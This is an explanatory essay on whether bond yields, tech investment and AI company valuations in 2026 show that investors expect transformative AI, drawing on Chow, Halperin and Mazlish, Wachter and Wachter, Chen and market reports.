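| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

In the model, a 63% chance of transformative AI over thirty years raises the annual interest rate by 3.1 points, close to the maximum possible increase of 3.5. This is why the balance between growth and extinction hardly affects the rate. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% only raises the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%, because after a decade or two of 30% growth an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing.

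The results are also fairly robust to pessimistic assumptions about growth. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that growth would stop by 2053, Cotra's timeline still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

The model's weak spot is its starting level. It gives a real rate of 2.8% without AI, but actual real rates were lower and had been negative for part of 2022. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out saving for emergencies, among other things. They rely on the difference between rates with and without AI, but nobody can observe the rate without it. An ageing population that saves heavily for retirement might have pushed that rate well below 1.6%, in which case the prospect of AI could already have been raising rates somewhat,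 though not plausibly by thirteen percentage points.

### Whether rates have followed growth before

The argument fails if real interest rates do not respond to expected growth. Some earlier research found little connection, but most of it estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation, usually based on past inflation, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real. They compared ten-year real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten years. For the United States and Britain, they also compared fifteen- and twenty-year yields with growth over those periods. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Based on the line fitted to their ten-year data, the US yield at the end of 2022 implies growth of 2.6% a year, although they warn against taking this forecast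 seriously. The time periods overlap, the four economies tend to rise and fall together, and inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades.

Their 2023 paper adds a broader test. It uses surveys in which professional forecasters predict inflation and growth over the next ten years in 89 countries, so that forecasts could replace guesses from past inflation. After adjusting for the risk that governments default, Chow and colleagues estimated how much the real rate changes when expected growth changes:

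change in r = α + β × change in expected growth.

If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else interferes, β is an estimate of σ. β ranged from 0.2 to 1 across the different versions. The average for inflation-linked bonds alone was 0.56, so one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about half a point higher. If that relationship held for a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by almost 16 points. Even with a β of 0.2, they would rise by more than 5 points.

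That extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. To keep out noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between one survey and the next, so the shifts they studied were small. The direction of the effect is well supported, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in year-to-year changes in real rates. The regressions also don't establish that expected growth caused those changes. The 2023 version describes a plan to test for causation using patent announcements, but doesn't include the results.

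Evidence on extinction risk is much thinner, since nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. The best studies look at people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment in Malawi, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly gloomy beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how a bond market would respond if everyone faced the same risk at once. Cold War surveys might have helped, but accounts of them conflict. The 2023 essay reports that people who feared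 nuclear war saved less, while the paper says that three of the four studies it cites link greater fear to more saving.

### The bet on rising rates

Anyone convinced that investors are wrong about AI could bet that interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues suggested selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. One fund they named, LTPZ, holds long-term TIPS with a duration of about twenty years. By the usual rule of thumb, a three-point rise in yields would cut its price by 60%. Investors who did not want to sell short themselves could buy a fund that did it for them. The most aggressive, TTT, is designed to return three times the opposite of the return on long-term Treasury bonds, and Chow and colleagues calculated that it would gain 162% from the same rise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,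 had already written that he was betting against thirty-year bonds.

They warned that the trade carried risks. Yields could fall before they rose and force the trader to close the position, or AI could kill everyone before other investors came to expect it. They also suggested that someone who expects extinction could borrow at low fixed rates and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research. This would work even if other investors never changed their minds, because the borrower benefits when the money is spent.

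The short sellers would have made a decent profit, but far less than 60%. Between the end of 2022 and late November 2026, the thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% to about 3.2%. That increase alone would cut the price of a bond fund with a twenty-year duration by about 27%. But short sellers have to pay the interest that the fund's owners earn, which would have reduced their profit to about 20% after inflation, before fees and the interest earned on their cash.

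Someone who had made the bet earlier would have done better. Thirty-year Treasury bonds issued in the summer of 2020, at yields of just over 1%, traded at around half their face value in October 2026, according to Richter (2026), in *Long-Term Treasury Yields Buffeted by Hot Inflation and Cracks in AI Mania*. Much of that fall came before the essay, since the thirty-year real yield rose by two points during 2022 alone. The bet could also lose money quickly. Richter reports that in mid-October 2026 shares in AI companies plunged, investors fled to Treasury bonds, and the ten-year yield fell by 29 basis points in 24 hours. If longer yields had fallen as much, a fund like TTT would have lost about 16% in a day.

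The profit doesn't show that the reasoning behind the bet was right, because Christiano, or anyone else who predicted the rise, could have been wrong about its cause.

### Real yields at the end of 2026

| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | below −1% | below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 31 March 2026 | – | 2.75% |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% |
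| Early December 2026 | 2.95% | – |

The two earliest rows come from Chow and colleagues. Halperin quoted the March 2026 figure to Beckworth (2026) in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The November yields come from the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026), and the latest yield comes from Lange (2026) in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

These yields are high by recent standards. On 19 November the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002, as *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports. In July it had sold them at 2.438%. But the record for the ten-year yield is 4.41%, set in January 2000 near the peak of the dot-com boom, and that can be explained without transformative AI. Yields also change from week to week. The Treasury's ten-year series rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on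 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). By the ceiling formula, a 3% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the yield by about the same amount.

Comparing bonds of different lengths gives more information than a single yield because, as Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin, the rate for each period reflects, among other things, how much growth investors expect in that period. In the worked example, where growth may jump at year five, a five-year bond still yields 3%, but the implied rate for the following five years is 12.5%. In November 2026, the five-year real yield was 2.58%, and the implied rate was about 3.0% for the following five years and about 3.4% for 2036 to 2056. An investor who was confident of 30% growth by 2040 would not lend at those rates.

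### What has pushed yields up

Investors had several reasons to demand higher yields in 2026. Financial Express' *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades* cites the war between the United States and Iran first, which raised oil prices. Inflation reached 3.7% in September, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate that month. Government debt had also passed $40 trillion. Between the start of the war and mid-October, the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 1.35 percentage points.

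Fear of inflation cannot by itself explain the rise in TIPS yields, because TIPS protect their owners from inflation. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary ten-year bonds with TIPS from late February to September and found that the rise in TIPS yields accounted for most of the rise in ordinary bond yields. At the November auction, the gap between the two yields implied that investors expected inflation to average only 2.15% over the next ten years. Inflation can still raise TIPS yields indirectly, because the central bank raises interest rates to fight it.

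AI companies' borrowing may also have pushed up interest rates. They had borrowed almost $500 billion for data centres, chips and other AI projects by the end of October 2026, compared with about $200 billion in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg data reported by Stocktwits. When companies compete with governments for the same savings, both have to pay higher interest. In *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) linked borrowing by AI companies and governments to the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade across major economies.

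This would be a different effect of AI on interest rates from the one Chow and colleagues describe. A company that borrows to build data centres pushes up rates whether it expects many subscribers or expects to automate the whole economy. Halperin told Beckworth that such borrowing was probably raising rates already, but he still saw no sign that investors expected explosive growth.

Analysts disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent rise in long-term yields. Financial Express reports that the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly because of hopes for growth and less because of borrowing. Christian Stracke of the bond manager PIMCO considered AI companies' demand for capital the main cause.

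Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, blamed government debt for keeping long-term yields up. Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* describes the early November crash in AI shares, which he called a natural experiment. Two-year and ten-year yields fell, but the implied rate for the ten years starting in 2036 did not. Brooks argued that this rate should have fallen too if the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields. The US deficit in the last fiscal year was $1.99 trillion, about four times what AI companies had borrowed by October.

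Brooks's test is better at ruling out a borrowing boom than at ruling out an expectation of transformative AI. Investors might decide that today's AI companies are overpriced but still expect AI to transform the economy after 2036, and the implied rate for those years would then also have stayed the same.

The rise began well before the war. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It uses TIPS prices and four models that try to remove the compensation investors demand for holding long bonds. On average, the estimates rose by 1.16 percentage points from their low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

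Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the natural rate within a day either side of important news. Fifty-two pieces of news about the government's budget accounted for 0.23 points, or about a fifth of the rise. The rate fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings and around releases of new AI models. The researchers call the rest of the increase a puzzle. Their method would miss expectations that changed gradually, as people tried the models at work or read about them, so it doesn't show that AI had no upward effect. But budget news explained so little of the rise that the results do undermine the obvious alternative explanation, which is US deficits.

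Real rates have also risen abroad, as Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) found for the advanced economies, so a purely American explanation is probably incomplete. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest looking at global causes, such as geopolitical tension and changes in how much people save. Transformative AI would also be a global cause, but there is no particular reason to credit it with whatever part of the rise the other explanations don't account for.

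### How much transformative AI today's yields could contain

The ceiling formula can also be used to calculate the lowest probability investors must assign to transformative AI arriving before a bond matures, given how much that prospect has raised the bond's yield. This minimum depends heavily on how much of the rise in yield one attributes to AI.

| Share of the rise due to transformative AI | Minimum chance by 2036 (ten-year bond) | Minimum chance by 2056 (thirty-year bond) |
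|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the rise since the end of 2022 | 3% | 9% |
| All of the rise since the end of 2022 | 13% | 38% |
| All of the rise since early 2022 | 33% | 66% |

These minimums assume that money becomes worthless when AI arrives. If investors instead expect 30% growth, and AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, the middle row becomes 19% and 42%. The bottom row is hard to believe because yields in early 2022 were still unusually low after the pandemic and central banks were about to raise rates sharply. Chow and colleagues attributed the rise during 2022 mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. ING's estimate supports the top row.

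The thirty-year bond is therefore weak evidence about whether markets expect transformative AI in the 2040s and 2050s. A substantial chance of it by then is consistent with today's yields only if other forces are holding rates down.

Suppose investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years and the same yearly risk after that. The ten-year real yield would be about 8 percentage points higher than without AI if they expected explosive growth, and about 14 points higher if they expected extinction. Since the actual yield is 2.95%, the yield without AI would in that case have to be between about −5% and −11%. Even a median date of 2040, Cotra's 2022 forecast, would add 3 to 5 points.

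Forecasts that put advanced AI decades away fit today's yields more easily. The 2023 paper cites surveys in which the median machine learning researcher expected AI to outperform people at every task around 2060, and another survey in which the median economist put human-level AI after 2070. But people who build AI, or invest in it as Aschenbrenner does, often expect such systems far sooner. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that people in San Francisco were moving tens or hundreds of billions of dollars because they believed explosive growth or extinction would come within ten years, five years or even one.

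Halperin's own position in 2026 is narrower than the 2023 essay might suggest. He told Beckworth that interest rates are a "gut check" on forecasts of growth above 10% or 30%, but that they could not reliably distinguish growth of 5% from the present 2% or 3%, even though 5% would be astounding by American standards. He thought it entirely plausible that AI companies would keep growing very fast and produce something like the late-1990s boom. Similarly, the line that Chow and colleagues drew through past yields and growth gives growth of about 4% a year at a ten-year real yield of 2.95%. Halperin also considers a much greater acceleration possible in the long run, if AI comes close to automating all human work.

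Halperin's two interviewers, Benzell and Fradkin, asked him whether rates would give any warning. Benzell had once called the argument "so dumb" in an online comment, but he accepted it after Halperin explained that it concerned only the most extreme outcomes, not a world where AI takes over 60% of jobs. Fradkin remained unconvinced. He doubted that enough investors would expect 30% growth before huge construction projects and other statistics had made it obvious, so he thought rates would rise too late to be useful. Halperin replied that power plants and data centres take time to build, while interest rates can rise as soon as investors expect the growth. That is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because investors need some reason to change their minds. If that reason is the construction boom, anyone watching the construction could see the growth coming at the same time.

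Halperin declined to turn interest rates into a probability of transformative AI. His forecast relied more on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months. He cited a projection, which allowed for an eventual slowdown in spending on computers, that AI would complete year-long tasks half the time by 2039. When he also required near-perfect reliability and a wider range of work, his estimate moved to the late 2040s.

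He said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real rates rose by another percentage point. The ten-year real yield was then about 1.8% and the thirty-year 2.6%. By December 2026 the ten-year yield had risen by 1.15 points, while the thirty-year yield was up by about 0.6 points in late November. Temporary action by the Federal Reserve would raise the ten-year yield more than the thirty-year, which fits this pattern. But so would a new belief that transformative AI might arrive within the next ten years, because a thirty-year bond spreads the effect of that chance over three times as many years.

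## The case that investment and share prices already assume it

The opposing case starts from technology companies' spending, because companies don't usually invest this heavily in a product they expect to stay small. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lasting buildings and equipment, here largely data centres and chips). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than a year earlier. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after such spending, down from $209 billion the year before.

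### From spending to growth

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how much growth would justify the spending. They add Oracle to the four companies. Together the five spent $155 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 came to $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecoms investment in the late 1990s. For 2027, they estimate spending of $1,090 billion, based on the companies' disclosed contracts, leases and plans.

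Their central assumption is that the last dollar each company invests at least breaks even. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where K is its stock of equipment and buildings, z is productivity and α is one third. Each additional chip earns less than the one before. A company that doubles its stock can therefore earn the same return on the last chip only if z has doubled too. This makes it possible to infer the rise in productivity that managers believe in from the growth of the stock.

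AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will have invested $2,452 billion. If J is the factor by which they want the stock to grow, then

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J].

The first term replaces old equipment in the first year, the second expands the stock, and the third maintains the larger stock for three more years. The answer is J = 2.7, so managers who expect to break even must believe that AI productivity has jumped by about that factor.

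The AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom. Multiplying that by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, and the investment figures imply no more than that. To get larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and the same chance again in 2030. They chose 50% because it is the point of greatest uncertainty.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | AI productivity compared with before the boom | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year |
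|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | one | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 2.8% |
| Singularity | two | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 8.3% |

Despite its name, the middle scenario falls far short of 30% annual growth, as does the highest scenario. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has predicted millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners. Wachter and Wachter equate this to 300 million additional skilled workers, which would require roughly one more jump than their singularity scenario includes.

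Their long-run growth rate of about 7% comes from share prices instead of investment. If investors require a return r and expect dividends to grow at a constant rate g, then

dividend ÷ share price = r − g.

In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter add an equity premium of 5% to a thirty-year real yield of 2.7%, which gives a required return of about 8%. To earn that return at the current dividend yield, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. In the model, the AI sector grows at this rate if there is a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. The whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it.

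This part of the argument is weak. In early 2000 the S&P 500 also yielded about 1.1% and real bond yields were above 4%, so the same calculation would have given growth of about 8% a year. US dividends have grown much more slowly since. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if the economy doesn't grow. If investors require a premium of 3% instead of 5%, the implied growth rate falls below 5%.

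In the model, if investors are fairly cautious, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. Growth comes in rare jumps. Investors value a bond mainly for the years in which growth disappoints, so they accept a low return on it. Shares pay most after a jump, when everyone is richer, so investors demand a higher return to hold them. If investors minded risk much less, the safe rate would rise by up to two points.

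Bondholders could therefore share these expectations without revealing them. Wachter and Wachter also point out that faster growth would shrink government debt relative to the economy. They estimate that the lower risk of default could cancel 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in US Treasury yields.

The 2023 model of interest rates produced much larger increases because it assumed a much larger event, with growth of 30% every year once AI arrives. The half-point increase here reflects a 4% annual chance of a jump that, at most, nearly doubles consumption. It leaves out the 50% chances in 2029 and 2030, which by the same formula would raise the one-year rate by about 2.5 points in each of those years but the thirty-year bond yield by less than 0.2 points.

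### Whether the spending has to break even

Managers can misjudge demand, as they did when telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method measures what managers believe and that the boom has not yet appeared in productivity statistics.

A race to be first could also lead to overbuilding, even if every manager is rational. Suppose five companies compete for a $1 trillion market that only one will win, and each thinks it has a 40% chance. Each can justify spending $400 billion, so together they may spend $2 trillion. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz described this problem in research races in 1980.

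To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only one to survive. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so every company is planning for a lot of growth. But the test doesn't rule out a race, because a company can profitably triple its data centres by taking customers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do.

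Some of the investment may be defensive. If Alphabet expects to lose $50 billion a year in search profits unless it builds a better chatbot than its rivals, the chatbot can pay for itself without adding anything to the economy. So assuming that the investment will break even isn't enough to infer faster economic growth.

The choice of inputs matters less. The implied jump would still be 2.0 times if spending in 2027 fell back to its 2025 level, and 2.2 times if AI equipment lost only 15% of its value each year. Higher prices also complicate the estimate, because Wachter and Wachter treat every dollar as additional equipment, while Meta attributed part of an increase in its 2026 budget to more expensive components.

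So far the companies have spent more than the forecasts used in the model. By October, the four largest planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, compared with $690 billion in the model. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

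Shareholders seem less convinced than managers. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon and Alphabet had also missed analysts' forecasts for sales and profits, so spending was not the only reason for the fall. Still, investors would have had little reason to object to the spending if they had been sure that every new data centre would at least earn back its cost.

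Wachter and Wachter compare the boom with American railways. Owners abandoned about 63% of the track that existed at the peak, but only decades later, and income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. A railway built twenty years too early could still be used when demand arrived, but a data centre needs customers almost immediately because its chips have a useful life of four years.

### What profits today's valuations need

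Investors still valued AI companies in trillions of dollars after the sell-off of autumn 2026. Nvidia's market value fell from $5.58 trillion on 1 October to $3.64 trillion on 3 December, according to *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (finanzen.at, 2026). Alphabet, which owns one of the largest cloud businesses, lost $500 billion in one day in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts that fall at almost 13%, which implies that Alphabet was still worth about $3.4 trillion.

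On 19 November, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to list its shares. It sold them at $83, and they closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives Anthropic's value at the close as $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised but not yet issued. Its rival OpenAI was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

A simple calculation shows what Anthropic would have to earn. Suppose investors require 10% a year, the company pays them nothing until 2036, and they then value it at 20 times its annual profit. The formula used above for dividends gives that multiple for a company that pays out all its profit and grows by 5% a year. The profit it needs in 2036 is

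value today × 1.10¹⁰ ÷ 20 = $1.8 trillion × 2.59 ÷ 20 = $233 billion.

This is about 40% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX would together earn in a year at the third-quarter pace LaC News24 reports.

The sales Anthropic would need to earn a given profit depend on its profit margin. The broker Needham thinks Anthropic could eventually keep more than 35% of its revenue as operating profit, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*. At a 35% margin and a 20% tax rate, Anthropic would need sales of about $830 billion. Alphabet's annual revenue is already about $500 billion, and Amazon's management thinks its cloud business alone could reach $1 trillion within five to ten years.

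Anthropic could therefore justify its price by becoming somewhat larger than Google. That would be an extraordinary commercial success, but its sales would equal less than 1% of today's world economy. If investors required a return of 15% a year, Anthropic would need $364 billion in profit and $1.3 trillion in sales.

These figures hold only if Anthropic is certain to succeed. If it might fail and leave its shareholders with nothing, it has to earn more in the futures where it succeeds.

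| Chance of success | Profit needed in 2036 if it succeeds | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $233 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| 50% | $467 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 10% | $2.3 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

Sales in the bottom row equal about a quarter of today's US economy, and a company could hardly reach them without transforming much of the work people do. Investors could therefore be paying Anthropic's price because they are confident it will become another Google, or because they see a 10% chance of something much bigger.

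Analysts' published reasoning is closer to the top of the table. The research firm Melius and Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, both value the company as one that sells a product. According to Asianet Newsable, Melius set a two-year target of $155 a share, based partly on eventual earnings of more than $5 a share, or about $93 billion a year for the whole company. Damodaran arrived at only about $76 a share because of data centre costs and regulation.

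By the same arithmetic, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI would together need annual profits of about $870 billion if Nvidia and OpenAI also paid nothing out until 2036. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario would add about $1.7 trillion a year to US output at its current size. The three companies' profits would have to equal about half of that, so their shareholders probably expect more than the moderate scenario, large sales abroad, or both, though profits on this scale don't require growth of 30% a year.

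### Why share prices are a poor gauge

In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say it is futile to infer investors' expectations of AI from share prices. One reason is that transformative AI could raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. Take a company that earns $10 a year forever. If investors require a 5% return, it is worth $200. If AI doubles its profit to $20 but investors now require 15%, its value falls to about $133.

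The balance of the two effects for shares as a whole depends on how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. In the model that Wachter and Wachter use for interest rates, the effects cancel exactly. A claim on everything the economy consumes costs 49.5 times a year's consumption, whatever people expect of AI. Their estimate of 7% growth, by contrast, assumes that the required return stays at 8% however fast investors expect the economy to grow. They justify this by assuming that investors around the world supply capital at a fixed price, but that is hard to maintain if AI changes growth worldwide.

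The gains may also go to customers or governments instead of shareholders. OpenAI has cut the price of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers. A government might nationalise a company that develops transformative AI, or the company's shareholders may have only limited rights to its profits. In 2023, the public also could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Chow and colleagues noted that if investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would have included OpenAI.

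AGI might destroy the advantages that make current leaders valuable. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, yet the company had the worst trading day in its history. Chittum reports that investors feared AI would take business from search, where growth had slowed to 12% from 19% at the start of the year. Nvidia could face a more extreme version of the same problem, because an AI that designs chips as well as Nvidia's engineers do would also be available to its competitors.

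News about a single company can move its share price enough to hide any change in expectations about AI. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. When the board reinstated him eleven days later, the shares rose by more than 30%, according to finanzen.at's *3 Numbers That Show Nvidia Stock Is Cheaper Than You Think* (2026). On 4 December they fell by nearly 8% after a report that the company would delay a regulatory filing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing*, which also mentions disappointing revenue at OpenAI. Anthropic's valuation was also unstable before it had a share price. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later.

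Share prices can't reliably show investors' fear of extinction either, because higher profit forecasts can offset its effect. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, but also forecast 11% higher profits if humanity survives, share prices will stay about the same.

One reader of the appendix defended chip shares as an indicator, arguing that investors who expect transformative AI should value chip makers more highly relative to other companies, even if higher interest rates push all share prices down. The reader added that most chip makers were listed companies and that private competitors would struggle to displace them. Nvidia's share price had already risen about 161% less than a year after the reader first suggested watching such shares.

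Comparing chip shares with other shares removes much of the interest-rate problem. But chip shares also outperform when AI is merely a popular product, so the comparison measures expected chip sales better than it measures expectations of transformation.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors may even buy AI shares because they fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models people who expect that a sudden leap in AI would make them poorer and who buy AI shares to limit their losses. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, outlined the argument, and AI agents wrote almost all of the paper. Chen warns in the preface that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written, but the results for share prices don't depend on it.

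In the model, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary investors, mostly because they lose income from work. They therefore consume 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. Since they are poorer and quite averse to risk, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them as it was before.

AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier amount, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. Like fire insurance, AI shares therefore pay most when investors need the money most, which is why investors bid up their price.

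The hedge is incomplete because most of the gains go to people who own private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. Ordinary investors can't buy these, so they can't fully protect themselves against the singularity, a situation economists call an incomplete market. If they could buy private AI capital, they would share fully in the gains, so the singularity would no longer make them poorer and most of the extra price of listed AI shares would disappear.

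The price of a share as a multiple of its annual dividend is approximately

P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = 0.905 × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − x) × m × G].

Here p is the annual chance of a singularity, x is the chance that it kills everyone, m is the factor by which a dollar becomes more valuable afterwards (3.2), and G is the factor by which the dividend grows. The number 0.905 combines impatience with the effect of ordinary growth. For a company outside AI, with p at 1% and no risk of extinction, A is 0.93 and the shares cost about 13 times their dividend, compared with 9.5 times if there were no chance of a singularity. The formula overstates the price of AI shares because AI companies' portion of all dividends can't keep doubling, so Chen calculates those prices step by step.

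| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If the singularity has a 1% chance of arriving each year and investors expect it to cut their own consumption by a quarter, they pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Extinction risk reduces the extra price because AI shares are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to collect. With a 20% chance of extinction, investors still pay 1.7 times as much.

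In the model, such a motive can be large, but there is little evidence that it is large in practice. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but the fast growth of technology companies' profits could explain that gap without any insurance motive. The model also produces much lower prices than the actual market, where the S&P 500 costs about 94 times its dividends. The richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares, and because they depend less on wages than other people do, they have less need to insure against losing them.

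Anthropic's listing gave ordinary investors access to some of the capital previously out of reach. Under the model, this should make other AI shares slightly less valuable as insurance. But the company sold only 980 million shares, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), or about 5% of the total including those promised to employees. Investors also can't buy shares in AI companies that haven't been founded yet.

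Chen disagrees with Wachter and Wachter about whether a leap in AI would leave shareholders poorer or richer. Investors who expect to be poorer should accept a lower average return on AI shares, since they hold them as insurance. Returns over the next few years may not show which view is right, because until a leap comes, AI shares would probably disappoint their owners whether they were bought as insurance or in a bubble.

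## The case that a correct bet would never pay out

Investors who buy shares in an AI company assume they will collect its profits and have some use for the money. Some people who follow AI closely doubt both. In an online discussion about how to read AGI forecasts from market prices, one participant argued that traders will price in AGI only if they expect something like today's legal and property system to outlast it. The participant reasoned that if AI might be a bubble, and traders who are right about AGI might gain nothing anyway, traders will leave AGI out of prices even if it is extremely valuable and coming soon. The participant limited this claim to very powerful future systems. Today's AI products earn money under existing law, so investors can price them like any other product.

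Another participant argued that because a bet pays in dollars, a large enough change in the economy would change what the payout is worth. A trader could forecast the date of AGI perfectly and still go unpaid, and that risk might outweigh the risk of getting the date wrong.

Situational Awareness lost most of its clients' money in July 2026 because its lenders would not wait for its forecast to come true. The argument that a correct bet never pays out would apply even to a trader who could wait forever.

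### Four ways to be right and still unpaid

If AI kills everyone, no asset pays anyone, so the risk of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one asset to another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers Anthropic's shares a far better buy than its junior debt, which yields about 8.5%. The possibility that Anthropic might kill everyone doesn't affect this comparison, because in that case "the stock and the bond perform identically."

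AI might instead make people so rich that money hardly matters, though some things would stay scarce. The blogger Sergey notes in *Will all this AI investment pay off?* that more people want a townhouse in Manhattan than Manhattan has room for, and he gives money a 90% chance of surviving AGI. Shareholders could still use their wealth to outbid others for land, so an extra dollar would keep some value even if machines made nearly everything else free.

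Even if money keeps its value after transformative AI arrives, the payout from a correct bet might go to someone else. Property-rights risk is the chance that, after transformative AI arrives, nobody honours a financial claim held today, or that a government taxes it away. A government might also nationalise the company an investor bet on, or tax away its profits. The company might issue so many new shares that the old ones represent very little, or an AI might take what people own.

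Finally, the investor may own the wrong company, since AGI might come from a firm that does not exist yet. Sergey expects that firm to keep most of the gains, even though it would need to buy AI chips from their owners.

Sergey multiplies rough odds for these conditions:

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 2%.

The numbers are the chances that today's companies build AGI by 2040, that the investor picks the right one of five, that humanity survives, that money survives, and that governments let shareholders keep enough of the gains to justify any investment made today. They are guesses, as Sergey says. An investor could also buy shares in all five companies, which removes the need to pick a winner and raises the combined chance to 10%, though each dollar then buys only a fifth as much of the winner. At 2%, the winning payoff has to be 50 times the stake to break even. If a dollar is worth one-twentieth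 as much by then, the payoff has to be 1,000 times the stake.

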